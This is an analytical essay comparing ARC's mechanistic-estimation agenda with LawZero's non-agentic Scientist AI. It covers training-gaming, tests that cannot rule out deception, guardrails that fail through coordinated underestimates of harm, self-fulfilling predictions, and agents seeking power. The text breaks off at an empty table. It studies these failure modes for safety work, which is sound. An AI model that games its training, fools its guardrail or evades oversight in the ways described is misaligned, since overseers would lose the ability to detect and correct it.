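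The task is to estimate the average score of the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰, which is about 1.07 billion. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counted with repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For instance, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so it scores −1. The numbers from 1 to 8 score +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1 and −1. An average of zero would mean that exactly half of the numbers have an even count.

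Suppose there is time to factorise only m of the numbers, and their scores add up to T. Someone who relies on sampling assumes that the other numbers have the same average, T/m. The estimate for the whole range is then

[T + (2³⁰ − m) × T/m] / 2³⁰ = T/m.

The mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that a number is as likely to score +1 as −1, and that one number's score tells us nothing about another's. The numbers that nobody has checked therefore add nothing to the expected total:

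[T + (2³⁰ − m) × 0] / 2³⁰ = T/2³⁰.

If 520 out of 1,000 numbers have an even count, T is 520 − 480 = 40. Sampling then estimates the average as 0.04, which would mean that 52% of all the numbers have an even count. The mechanistic estimate of the average is 0.00000004, which would mean that 50.000002% do.

If the presumptions are right, the mechanistic estimate is far better. The average of 1,000 fair coin tosses, scored this way, is typically about 0.03 from zero, while the average of 2³⁰ tosses is typically about 0.00003 from zero. The 20 even counts above the expected 500 are therefore mostly luck, which is how the mechanistic method treats them.

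If the presumptions are wrong, the mechanistic estimate may be very inaccurate. If 52% of all the numbers had turned out to have an even count, a large enough sample would have revealed it, but the mechanistic estimate would have stayed near 50% until somebody checked a large share of the numbers or found a reason for the imbalance. Mathematicians have proved that the average score approaches zero as the range grows, but not that the scores are unrelated. ARC holds that if they are related, some heuristic argument explains how, and that the estimator could use this argument as advice.

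Both methods can choose their m numbers at random, but they lead to different conclusions about the numbers nobody has checked. This is also why ARC thinks the mechanistic approach could help against deception. An AI that recognises tests might behave well in all of them, and sampling would suggest that it behaves well everywhere. A mechanistic estimate would include only the good behaviour seen in the tests until someone supplied an explanation that covered other situations.

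### The matching sampling principle

Sampling is hard to beat because a random sample usually represents the whole. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well.

A sampler can estimate a network's average output by running it on N random inputs and averaging the results. The expected squared error is the variance of the outputs divided by N. If the outputs are 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 0.25, so 10,000 runs give a typical error of half a percentage point. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets a mechanistic method achieve the same accuracy in roughly the same computing time.

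As it stands, the conjecture would be easy to satisfy by cheating, because the "explanation" could just state the correct average. ARC therefore requires the method to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, too many for the explanation to list all the answers. The conjecture still isn't fully formal, because ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic".

An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it. In a stronger version of the conjecture, a second program tracks the training and builds the explanation as the network learns, in about the time the training takes. Producing a network that developers could analyse would then take roughly twice as much computation. ARC thinks the program needs access to the training because most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a finished program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it does.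 If someone had scrambled a network's weights like this, studying them after training would not reveal how the network works.

ARC expects a method that always at least matches sampling to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. Making AI safe would require doing better than sampling. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, and an explanation of the network shows they are independent. The chance of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. A tester would need around 10¹⁸ runs to measure that directly, but about three million are enough to estimate the three chances separately and multiply them. Developers could then keep training the model until the estimated chance of catastrophe was low enough.

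### What ARC has achieved

ARC's clearest success is with multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer of artificial neurons feeds the next. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method for estimating the average output of such a network when its weights are random and its inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The method uses the input distribution to calculate the average, spread and finer features of the first layer's values, then uses those to calculate the same features for each later layer through to the output, without running the network. For wide networks, this is more accurate in theory and in practice than sampling, which runs the network on many random inputs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several other random problems, including one about random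 logical formulas.

A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, including how to deceive. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to keep the estimates accurate as training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

Even tiny trained networks are hard to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The largest language models have trillions. ARC has spent most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

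| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Full explanation, much cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood; roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly understood; no estimate that competes with sampling |

Researchers could work through every case by hand for the smallest network. The number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the calculation, so they couldn't do this for the network with 432 parameters. Instead, they worked out what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. For example, one roughly tracks the largest number so far. They used the same idea to design a network that is 99% accurate, but they couldn't derive the trained network's 95.3% accuracy from its weights. ARC says that for most of the larger networks in the collection, a mechanistic estimate as good as sampling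 would be a major breakthrough. In 2026 a commenter on an online forum claimed to have calculated the 432-parameter network's exact accuracy, but their code was private, so outsiders could not check the claim.

Three other parts of the plan are further behind. ARC has barely started on real data. It can define the inputs of a toy network exactly, but nobody can write down the distribution of questions that people ask a chatbot, so researchers would have to learn it from samples. ARC considers this safe because nothing has shaped the outside world to fool people, whereas training has shaped the model to look good to them. Researchers would also need a precise measure of good behaviour to train a system towards, and *A Mike's-Eye View* calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. Work on anomaly detection is mostly on hold. According to the same post, nobody has turned it into a well-defined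 conjecture, and the post's author can't say how it would work.

### Christiano's odds

When Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, he published unusually specific estimates of its chances:

| Claim | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| Existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman | 20–30% |
| Everything a computer program does has a good explanation | Very likely |
| Explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it to do it | Less than 50% |
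| ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete | About 10% |
| Effect of ARC's next few years of work on the risk of takeover | A cut of about 2%, for example from 20% to 19.6% |

A cut from 20% to 19.6% is 0.4 percentage points. As an invented example, suppose success would halve the risk of takeover, from 20% to 10%, and ARC's present work raises the chance of success from 6% to 10%. An extra 4% chance of a 10-point cut lowers the overall risk by 0.4 points. Christiano's figure also includes smaller ways the research might help. If the estimate is right, this would be an enormous benefit from one small organisation, but the estimate is very uncertain and comes from the person who was recruiting for the project.

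ARC will probably miss its main goals even if existing methods fail, according to its director's estimates. He sees the work as insurance, so ARC's use of a worst-case method doesn't show that he expects the worst case.

The same was true in 2021. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), published twelve days before the ELK report, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He thought this made it one of the worst problems there are, but he was not predicting that alignment would probably fail. ARC sounds gloomier on its website, where it says it expects modern techniques to cause severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough. But it adds that developers may be able to adapt before the results are catastrophic.

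Christiano's estimate of the chance of takeover is also separate from his 20–30%, although he says the two numbers are similar. Takeover could happen even if developers have methods that could work, because they might use them badly. It could also be avoided after those methods fail, if others find new ones or governments stop anyone from building AI that nobody can control. Christiano told a commenter that the chance of failing with adequate methods is one of the main arguments against working at ARC, because it means a researcher could do a lot of good by improving existing methods.

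Christiano favors working on a backup now, before existing methods fail. If they do fail, he expects that efforts to slow AI down will probably buy months or years, not decades. People would spend much of that time dealing with emergencies, and AI systems might not yet be good enough at original research to develop the backup themselves. He also doubts that watching the old methods fail would teach researchers much about how to replace them.

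By staying, ARC's researchers mainly show that they think the research could succeed. David Matolcsi, who worked there from October 2023 to January 2025, wrote that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success. He put the chance at about 0% and left, and he thought his colleagues would also do something else if they were as pessimistic. He added that with so much at stake, any higher number would have obliged him to stay. This is partly a joke, but it suggests he may have chosen the number to fit the decision.

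### What ARC holds fixed

ARC designs its research for a world in which training, however engineers adjust it, keeps producing systems that do whatever scores well. Christiano calls this training-gaming. Such a system behaves well under observation because bad behaviour lowers its score, and it may cheat when it expects not to be caught. Christiano says recent evidence has made this outcome look more likely, but he does not say it will happen. He claims ARC's methods would probably work even if it did, whereas much other research depends on engineers being able to steer training away from it. Training-gaming is therefore a working assumption for ARC, like the Bayesian network in the ELK report.

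Two other claims are better candidates for ARC's hard core. One is that tests of behaviour can't rule out a system that games its training. ARC raised this in 2021 as the problem of the two reporters with the same score. In 2026 Christiano made the same point about training in general, writing that a score based on behaviour can't depend at all on what a model does outside the situations used in training. ARC kept this claim when it gave up most of its first ideas for training the reporter, and when it turned from rare outputs in language models to the matching sampling principle.

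This narrow claim is hard to dispute, because no test can distinguish two systems that behave identically in every test. Good test results can still be useful evidence, since training may seldom produce a system that games the tests. Christiano must give this some weight, because he thinks existing methods are more likely to last than fail. ARC's core assumption implies that developers can't be certain from behaviour alone that a system is safe, not that the system is probably dangerous.

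The other candidate, which has guided ARC's work since about 2022, is that every computation has an explanation. Christiano calls it a bold bet, but ARC's researchers treat it much as Lakatos's physicist treated Newton's laws. When a heuristic argument gives the wrong answer, they conclude that they are missing a better one. Matolcsi described an awkward case, the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square tables filled with +1 and −1. Nearly all mathematicians expect it to be true, but he and his colleagues looked for a simple argument that it is and found none. That committed ARC to saying either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

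No single failure can refute the claim that an explanation exists, but evidence can count against the claims ARC has built around it. A network whose behavior nobody could estimate as well as sampling does would be evidence against the matching sampling principle. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag". Such failures would mostly count against the claim that explanations are feasible to find, which Christiano rates below 50%. ARC could abandon that claim and the whole project while still believing that the explanations exist.

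A mathematician who thought AI perfectly safe could accept both claims, because neither is about how dangerous AI is. ARC thinks the work is urgent because of the danger, and even a modest chance of disaster is enough to make it so.

### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi set out his doubts in three posts in spring 2025, with ARC's support. He had volunteered to explain the agenda to outsiders, but put this off for more than a year because he never fully understood how Christiano and Xu saw the agenda. He compared the project to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another planned the road in New York.

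Matolcsi's biggest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words occurred together in its training data. The full explanation would involve American politics, which isn't in the weights, so ARC has to let its method accept some regularities as brute facts. Matolcsi asked why the method wouldn't then also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves nicely whenever people ask it to, which would leave the problem of deception unsolved.

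He also thought the search for explanations might waste computing time. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A program that searches for the best explanation might rediscover Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, and run out of time before it reached anything to do with deception. ARC had no method for directing the search to the parts that matter.

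Other problems appear when an AI acts in the world. If it runs code or searches the internet, an explanation of its success has to include why those tools work. If it hires people or builds another AI, the natural explanation is that they are competent and want to do the job. But "the guard is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" explains the camera image equally well whether the guard protects the diamond or hacks the camera.

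One of his former colleagues basically agreed with a couple of the objections, including the one about having to explain everything, but took them to mean that the plan is extremely ambitious. The colleague counted brute facts among the more serious problems, but thought a good theory of heuristic arguments for neural networks would be useful even if the larger plan failed. After more discussion, the colleague accepted that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem of brute facts, because companies train their models on real data.

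Christiano answered in 2026, after his return. ARC had expected to treat some facts about pure computation as brute facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, but it now aims to explain all such facts. If a chess program becomes 96.2% less likely to win without its queen, ARC wants to predict that figure from the program's structure more accurately than it could by playing games. It allows brute facts only where data come from the outside world, and it prefers simpler ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that looks for simple facts shouldn't accept it without explanation.

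On wasted effort, he wrote that ARC no longer needs to decide in advance which behaviours to explain. ARC now hopes for one explanation of the whole network, about as large as the network and built up during training. He largely agreed with Matolcsi about AI systems that build other AI systems. An aligned AI might still fail to align its successor, and ARC can only offer it good methods.

Christiano's reply makes the plan clearer but doesn't make it look easier. He says it makes the agenda look more ambitious and moves the difficulty to the earlier steps. Instead of asking what to explain, ARC has committed to explaining everything, though it currently can't fully explain a network of 432 parameters. The advantage is that a failure would be easier to recognise. Matolcsi had written that he would be extremely impressed by a method that could explain several networks doing different simple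 tasks. He thanked Christiano for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to judge it.

### Objections to the 2026 plan

Some readers of Christiano's 2026 post thought he was too optimistic about everyone else's research. One asked how he could describe today's systems as misaligned and still give a 70–80% chance that today's methods will last until AI is broadly superhuman. Christiano replied that methods "break down", in his sense, when developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. A system can cheat on its tasks and still be far from that point. The commenter accepted this but still saw no deployed technique with a chance of scaling, since most of what companies call alignment consists of adjusting the tasks and rewards in training. Christiano counts such adjustments as existing methods and thinks they are more likely to help than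 the commenter does. If the commenter is right about them, ARC's research is worth much more as insurance than Christiano claims.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could find alignment in a network's weights. The same action may be helpful or harmful depending on what a person wanted and why, so explaining how the model produced it wouldn't show which it was.

Christiano's answers to other readers suggest a partial reply. Developers would use an explanation to estimate the probability of a specific event, such as investigators finding something badly wrong if they looked into an incident. He doesn't expect the explanation to include a statement like "the model is trying to take over". But the probability should jump when the model starts trying to take over, because the explanation has to include whatever makes the event more likely. He admits that this fails if no investigation would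 discover the takeover. The hardest case in the diamond example is therefore still open, and he says it will at some point require philosophical work on how to refer to the causes of what we observe.

A system that games its training might also learn to game the explanation. Christiano replied that a model can make its behaviour look right in every training situation, but a mechanistic score would depend on how the model produces that behaviour and what it would do in other situations. ARC would test its methods on paper against a model that is trying to get a good score, as in the builder and breaker game, but the methods aren't yet detailed enough to test properly this way.

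One reader warned that a compact explanation of how an AI does something difficult could help people build AI that does it more efficiently. If ARC succeeded, AI companies might use its results to make their systems more capable as well as safer. The risk is small while ARC is working on networks that find the second-largest number in a list, but it would grow as ARC succeeded.

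## LawZero's plan for an AI that predicts but does not act

LawZero wants to train a neural network that has no aims, whereas ARC wants to be able to explain a network whatever aims training has given it. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compared the AI he has in mind, which he calls the Scientist AI, to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. The Scientist AI would estimate what people and other AI systems are likely to do, including what might harm us, and report the results as probabilities.

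### Goals that nobody asked for

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the reasons for the plan and a first outline of the design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a more precise design and a mathematical argument that it would be safe.

Companies usually train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to continue text that people have written, and in imitating people it may also imitate their wish to survive or to get round a rule. The company then rewards the model for answers that people approve of, which may teach it to flatter them, since people often like being flattered. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues named the result implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that training produces without anyone specifying it. They think it is the root cause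 of misalignment.

In the earlier paper, Bengio and colleagues argued that an AI needs three things to be dangerous in this way: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but can't act. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has no preference if it is trained only for accuracy, but it acquires a slight one if one kind of animal counts twice in training. Bengio and colleagues think that removing any one of the three would prevent most ways of losing control. They want to keep the intelligence, remove the preferences, and restrict the system's actions to reporting probabilities, so that if one safeguard fails, the other remains.

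### How the Scientist AI would work

LawZero would first rewrite the training data to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X". Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would be recorded as facts. Everything else would be recorded as a claim, along with who made it, where and when. For example, the Flat Earth Society has written that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The data would record that the society stated this in 2025, not that it is true.

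The next step is to train a predictor, which estimates how likely any statement is, given any other. Its target is the Bayesian posterior. This is the set of probabilities that someone would reach by starting with a prior, meaning initial probabilities for every possible explanation of the world, and correctly updating them on all the data. In symbols, training should bring the predictor's answer Q(y | x) close to

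Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where P₀ is the prior, Dₙ is the n records in the data, and y is the statement in question, given x.

In an invented example, a company claims that its drug is safe. The drug has a 50% chance of being safe before the claim is considered, and the company would make the claim 95% of the time if the drug were safe and 60% of the time if it were not. The claim raises the probability that the drug is safe to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. If hospitals then record a reaction that is four times as likely with an unsafe drug, the probability falls to about 28%, but a system that imitated the company's press releases would still call the drug safe.

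The predictor also needs probabilities for facts that no record states. A component called the Explainer proposes hidden facts that could account for the records. Whenever somebody claims X, one of the proposed facts must be that X is true. Others might be that the speaker is lying or mistaken. The prior gives shorter explanations more weight. Each extra bit of length halves the weight, so an explanation ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of its weight.

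The target averages over all plausible explanations. Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well, and one implies a 40% chance that an action will kill somebody while the other implies no chance. The right estimate is the average, 20%. An AI that settled on the second explanation would approve the action.

Training must also be consequence-invariant, which means it never selects a model for the effects its answers have on the world. Suppose a company trained two forecasting systems, used both for a year, and kept the one whose forecasts came true more often. The company might end up with the system that was better at influencing events to match its forecasts. Under LawZero's plan, researchers could compare the two systems only on a fixed set of existing data. They could add what happened during the year to the data for a later training run, but only as more records for the model to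 explain.

The 2026 paper includes a formal version of this rule. If two futures were equally likely given the past, such as a coin landing heads or tails, training must treat a predictor exactly as it would treat a copy with heads and tails swapped. It then can't favour a predictor for bringing about heads. In one example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, partly depending on the predictor's forecast. A predictor with the same symmetry can't steer the number towards 10 from both sides, because swapping up and down would turn it into one that steers towards −10. It could still steer towards 0, because the swap leaves that target unchanged. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap, and add that the property is hard to check for by watching how a system behaves.

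The last part is a guardrail, which withholds answers when the predictor estimates that releasing them is too risky. Suppose the predictor estimates a 0.1% chance of some disaster if the system withholds an answer and a 0.2% chance if the system releases it. Releasing the answer roughly doubles the odds of disaster, which raises their natural logarithm by about 0.69. If the designers set the limit on this increase at 0.5, the system withholds the answer. The guardrail can also check actions that another AI proposes, which LawZero expects to be one of its main uses.

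### Why a dangerous predictor should be rare

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor can get past it by underestimating the harm. In the 2026 paper, a predictor is dangerous if its released answers would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with withholding every answer. The argument covers harms that require many such underestimates, or very large ones. To help an AI escape from human oversight, for example, a predictor would have to wrongly rate many separate steps as safe, and these errors would have to fit a single plan.

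Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands according to their training error, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior overall. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. According to Theorem 5.26, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

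The proof is a few lines long. Dangerous predictors make up at most a share R at the start, and they are at most C times as common in whichever band training reaches, so their share there is at most C × R. This bound is reassuring only if there are good reasons to think R and C are small.

R can be expected to be small because many errors have to coincide. As a toy case, suppose a disaster requires a predictor to underestimate harm on 20 particular questions, and the probability of each error is 0.1. If the errors are independent, the probability of all 20 is 10⁻²⁰. Even if training made such predictors 10¹⁵ times as common, the probability would be only 1 in 100,000.

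Now suppose that one predictor in 100 has a flaw that causes all 20 errors, and that in the other 99 each error has an independent probability of about 0.091. Overall, each error still has a probability of 0.1, so anyone who checked the questions one at a time would notice no difference. But the probability of all 20 errors is now about 0.01, 10¹⁸ times as high as before. If training made the flawed predictors 30 times as common, that probability would be about 0.3.

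Bengio and colleagues give their own example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that has to make 10,000 errors before the chatbot seriously harms 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They add that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. It doesn't need to, because R is defined as the actual share of dangerous predictors, however their errors are related. But this definition also means that the theorem provides no evidence that R is small.

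Errors in a neural network are unlikely to be independent, because the same weights produce all the answers, so a single simple error could make the guardrail fail. The guardrail compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. If the predictor treated its own answers as having no effect on the world, it would estimate the same risk either way, and the guardrail would let everything through. LawZero plans to train the predictor on questions about the effects of its answers, which should penalise this error, but other shared errors may be harder to anticipate. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous predictors could be much more common than they expect if training barely penalises the errors that matter for harm.

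LawZero expects C to be small because training is consequence-invariant. Nothing in it rewards a predictor for causing harm, so training could make dangerous predictors more common only if they shared some feature that it does reward. This is a good reason to doubt that training would aim for dangerous predictors, but it is easy to imagine it favoring them by accident. Disasters are rare in the data, so a predictor that always gives them a very low probability will be right about nearly every record. LawZero would therefore have to give questions about harm enough weight in training, which is one of the paper's requirements.

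### What the argument assumes and leaves out

Formally, the theorem needs little more than the existence of some finite C. A convincing case for safety needs several further assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Dangerous predictors are rare among predictors with similar training error | One flaw may cause many errors at once |
| Training does not make them much more common | A feature that training rewards may happen to go with underestimating harm |
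| The data and the prior are neutral | Somebody may have chosen the data to produce a harmful system |
| Even a perfect predictor would be safe behind the guardrail | Many small risks, each below the limit, may add up |
| The designers have specified the right harm | They may leave out something that matters |

Small risks could add up over many answers. Suppose 100 answers each raise the natural logarithm of the odds of disaster by 0.05, and the effects accumulate. Each answer would stay within a per-answer limit of 0.5, but together they would multiply the odds by about 148, raising a chance of 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%. The designers therefore need a separate limit for the whole period of use and have to show that the system stays within it.

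Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse by people, honest mistakes, agents built on top of the predictor, attacks through cleverly written questions, and cases in which several predictors interact. Excluding honest mistakes matters because they can be coordinated too. If the whole scientific literature underestimates a hazard, the posterior probably will as well. The theorem measures danger by the posterior, so a predictor could count as safe even though its answers would lead to a disaster.

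Neither R nor C can be calculated in practice. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would show that R is not small, but finding none would not prove that R is small. LawZero's public summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the chance of producing a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. It also states that the argument rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee, but a reader could easily think that somebody had estimated the chance.

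LawZero also claims in the summary that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This is plausible for the predictor, because an accurate one would not underestimate harm. The whole system still has a trade-off, since a stricter guardrail withholds more of the useful answers.

### Does this solve ARC's problem?

LawZero's answer to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem ARC started with, is to ask the predictor whether the diamond is in the vault, and never what a person watching the camera would say. These two questions are separate in the recast data. In ARC's terms, LawZero hopes to get the direct translator instead of the human simulator. One fact about the diamond can explain what many witnesses and sensors report, so it should be more compact than a separate account of what each witness would say.

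However, the statement "the diamond is in the vault" might come to mean something slightly different inside the network, such as "a careful investigator would conclude that the diamond is in the vault". The two agree in almost every record, so the data would provide little basis for telling them apart. Bengio and colleagues reply that a statement has to fit with translations, measurements, contradictions and many other claims, and that a wrong meaning would usually fail to fit at least one of them. This should work for most topics, but it is less convincing for tampering that no human investigator could detect, which is the case ARC cares about most.

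LawZero accepts that its design only partly solves ELK, because a network may contain information that it can't express in sentences. It says its safety argument doesn't need a full solution, because hidden information would be dangerous only if it led the predictor to underestimate harm in a coordinated way, and the bound already covers such predictors. This is correct, but it makes the argument depend even more on R being small.

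### Predictions that make themselves true

An AI that only answers questions can still affect what happens, because people act on its answers. Suppose people ask it how likely a bank is to fail. If it answers 5%, customers stay calm and the chance of failure is 5%. If it answers 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 90%. Both answers are accurate once people have heard them, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the AI should give. An AI with a hidden goal could pick the answer that leads to the outcome it prefers.

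In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer. That question has a single right answer and gives the AI nothing to choose, but the answer may be wrong once people have seen it. In the 2026 design, the predictor estimates what would follow from each possible answer, and separate code looks for answers that would still be accurate after their release. If there are several, the code chooses between them by a rule people can read and audit, such as preferring the answer least likely to cause harm.

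This is a good reply to the worry about hidden goals, because the choice no longer happens inside a network that nobody understands. But the system as a whole still chooses between a calm market and a bank run, and somebody has to write the rule for that choice. The 2025 paper also warns that a predictor trained with rewards for accuracy over a long period might learn to make the world more predictable. Consequence invariance is meant to prevent this by ruling out any reward for what happens after the answer.

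### LawZero's premises

LawZero's design depends on three claims, which together form its revealed core as far as outsiders can tell after sixteen months:

1. The danger comes mainly from goals that training instils without anyone asking for them.
2. An AI can be highly capable without such goals.
3. Researchers can build a safe design in time.

Someone could accept the first claim and reject the other two, in which case a halt would make more sense than LawZero's research.

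### Where the danger comes from

The best evidence of what LawZero fears is the design choices that make its predictor harder to build. Starting from an existing language model would be much easier, but such a model may already have absorbed human drives, so the long-term plan is to train the predictor from scratch. LawZero also gives up rewarding the predictor for success in the real world. These choices would make little sense if its researchers thought ordinary training was unlikely to instil unwanted goals.

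LawZero now describes "agentic extensions" of the Scientist AI as part of its current research. Bengio had such extensions in mind from the start. When he launched LawZero, he wrote that he wanted to find out how the Scientist AI could help design safe agents as well as guard against unsafe ones. Earlier in 2025, he and his colleagues had suggested that people might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend them against a dangerous one. LawZero's core objection is therefore to goals that training puts into a network without anyone's knowledge, rather than to any AI that acts. It accepts goals that people write into separate code where others can inspect them.

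The goals people choose can be dangerous too. An agent built on an honest predictor could still have reasons to preserve itself and gain power, even if its goal were written in plain English. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that asking the Scientist AI for plans could bring this problem back, because choosing the plans most likely to succeed resembles maximising a reward. They would rely on the guardrail to reject dangerous plans. The guardrail would then have to withstand a search for plans that look safe but aren't, which is harder than checking ordinary answers. The 2026 theorem does not cover this case, so LawZero's safety argument does not yet extend to the agents it is working on.

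People can also turn the predictor into an agent without LawZero's help. A user could ask it what a capable agent would do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened, and ask again. The 2025 paper describes this risk and proposes guardrails, security measures and laws against it. The design therefore protects people much less from deliberate misuse than from an AI pursuing goals that nobody intended.

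### Does capability need agency?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the best-known case against LawZero's second premise, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that agents will outcompete systems that only answer questions. An AI that must wait for a person to act on its advice will often be slower than one that acts by itself. It may also learn less, because an agent can choose which experiments to run and find out what works.

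Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can gather information without the predictor becoming an agent. Separate code can search databases, run programs and use other tools. The predictor only uses the results to answer the current question. If the code learns which tools to use, training must reward it only for reducing prediction errors, not for its effects on the world.

Researchers could use the same approach to choose experiments. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and both predict that a chemical will turn blue. Testing that chemical wouldn't help researchers choose between them. Testing a second chemical would show which theory is right if one predicts it will turn blue and the other predicts red. The Scientist AI can work out which test would reduce uncertainty most without preferring either theory. People would then decide whether to run it.

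This answers the objection that a predictor can't gather information, but it doesn't show that a predictor would learn as much as an agent. Companies improve their models partly by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, a method LawZero can't use. Bengio and colleagues argue that recasting the data removes no information, so a good enough predictor could in principle do anything a model that continues text can do. They have not tested this, and even if they are right, companies' best models now learn from much more than continuing text.

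In 2025 Bengio and colleagues used the game of Go to explain why an explicit model of the world might make learning more efficient. The rules of Go fit on a page, and a program that has them can generate as many practice games as it needs. But nobody can give an AI the rules of the real world. Bengio's group acknowledged that such methods had generally done less well when a program had to learn the rules itself, and that researchers had tried the group's preferred inference methods only on short explanations in particular fields.

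The premise could be true even if Gwern is right about competition, since highly capable predictors may be possible even if companies prefer agents because agents make more money. Bengio and colleagues largely agree about the incentives and think competition already favours more autonomous AI. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits if a safer system provides many of the same benefits, so their plan depends on political agreement as well as research.

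The premise would be hard to refute with a single experiment. If a predictor trained by LawZero's method pursued a goal, the researchers could blame an error in recasting the data or a flaw in training that had rewarded consequences. They could fix that part and keep the premise, as Lakatos would expect. But the premise would become much harder to defend if carefully built predictors kept developing goals, or if predictors kept performing far worse than agents with similar resources.

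### Is there enough time?

In January 2026 Bengio said that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. According to *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), he had felt "desperate" three years earlier and had no idea how to solve the problem. He was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals, and increasingly confident that they could do so in a reasonable number of years, before companies' systems became powerful enough for misalignment to cause terrible problems. He admitted that this view is not common among people who work on catastrophic risks from AI.

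His optimism came from a line of research rather than a single breakthrough, and he expressed it about six months before LawZero released its formal safety argument. It was also more about whether a solution exists than whether companies would use it, so he could have become much more hopeful about a safe design while remaining just as worried about what companies are building. He had earlier called the pressure on companies to automate work and cut costs "irresistible".

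The objection that the work will arrive too late is strong. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues list what a program for recasting the data must achieve but don't provide the program. The full system would then need training from scratch. To guard other AI systems, it would have to be at least as capable as they are, according to the 2025 paper, so each more powerful agent a company releases raises the standard LawZero has to meet.

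Bengio and colleagues answered this concern in 2025 with a policy they call "anytime preparedness". LawZero would work on quick and ambitious versions of its AI at the same time, so that it had something to offer whenever dangerous agents appeared. The quick version is an existing language model trained further to estimate harm. It could be ready far sooner, but it would offer weaker protection because it starts from a model that learned by imitating people. If dangerous agents appear before the ambitious version is ready, LawZero will have to rely on the kind of system its long-term plan is meant to replace.

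LawZero's work alone doesn't show that Bengio expects to finish in time, but his history suggests that the third premise is the least fixed. He says that he started this research in 2023 and that around then he had no idea how to solve the problem. He has since become confident of a solution but still thinks ordinary training can produce dangerous goals, so the first premise is the best candidate for LawZero's hard core.

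## Policy demands and joint statements as evidence

Bengio has become confident that researchers can build safe AI in time, but he still wants companies to stop building more capable systems. Whether these positions are consistent depends on the assumptions behind a policy demand, which can differ a lot from those behind a research agenda.

Someone who demands a halt has to think that all current research, taken together, probably won't make superintelligence safe in time. They also need a view on whether governments will cooperate. A researcher, such as a mathematician at ARC, can spend years on one method without an opinion on either question. Someone who demands a halt also asks other people to bear most of the burden. If a halt delays a medicine, for example, patients will suffer, so the person demanding it must think the danger is large enough to justify that.

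Demands are also strategic, which makes them harder to interpret. Campaigners may ask for more than they expect to get, as trade unions do in pay talks, or for less than they want because they think nobody would listen otherwise. Signing an open letter takes a minute, and most people lose nothing by doing it.

### What three demands require

Some people want governments to prohibit superintelligence. Others want to slow AI development, which AI companies now call pacing. The mildest demand is for audits and safety conditions that developers must meet before they train or release a system.

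| Demand | How likely catastrophe must be | How likely a technical solution must be | How likely international coordination must be |
|---|---|---|---|
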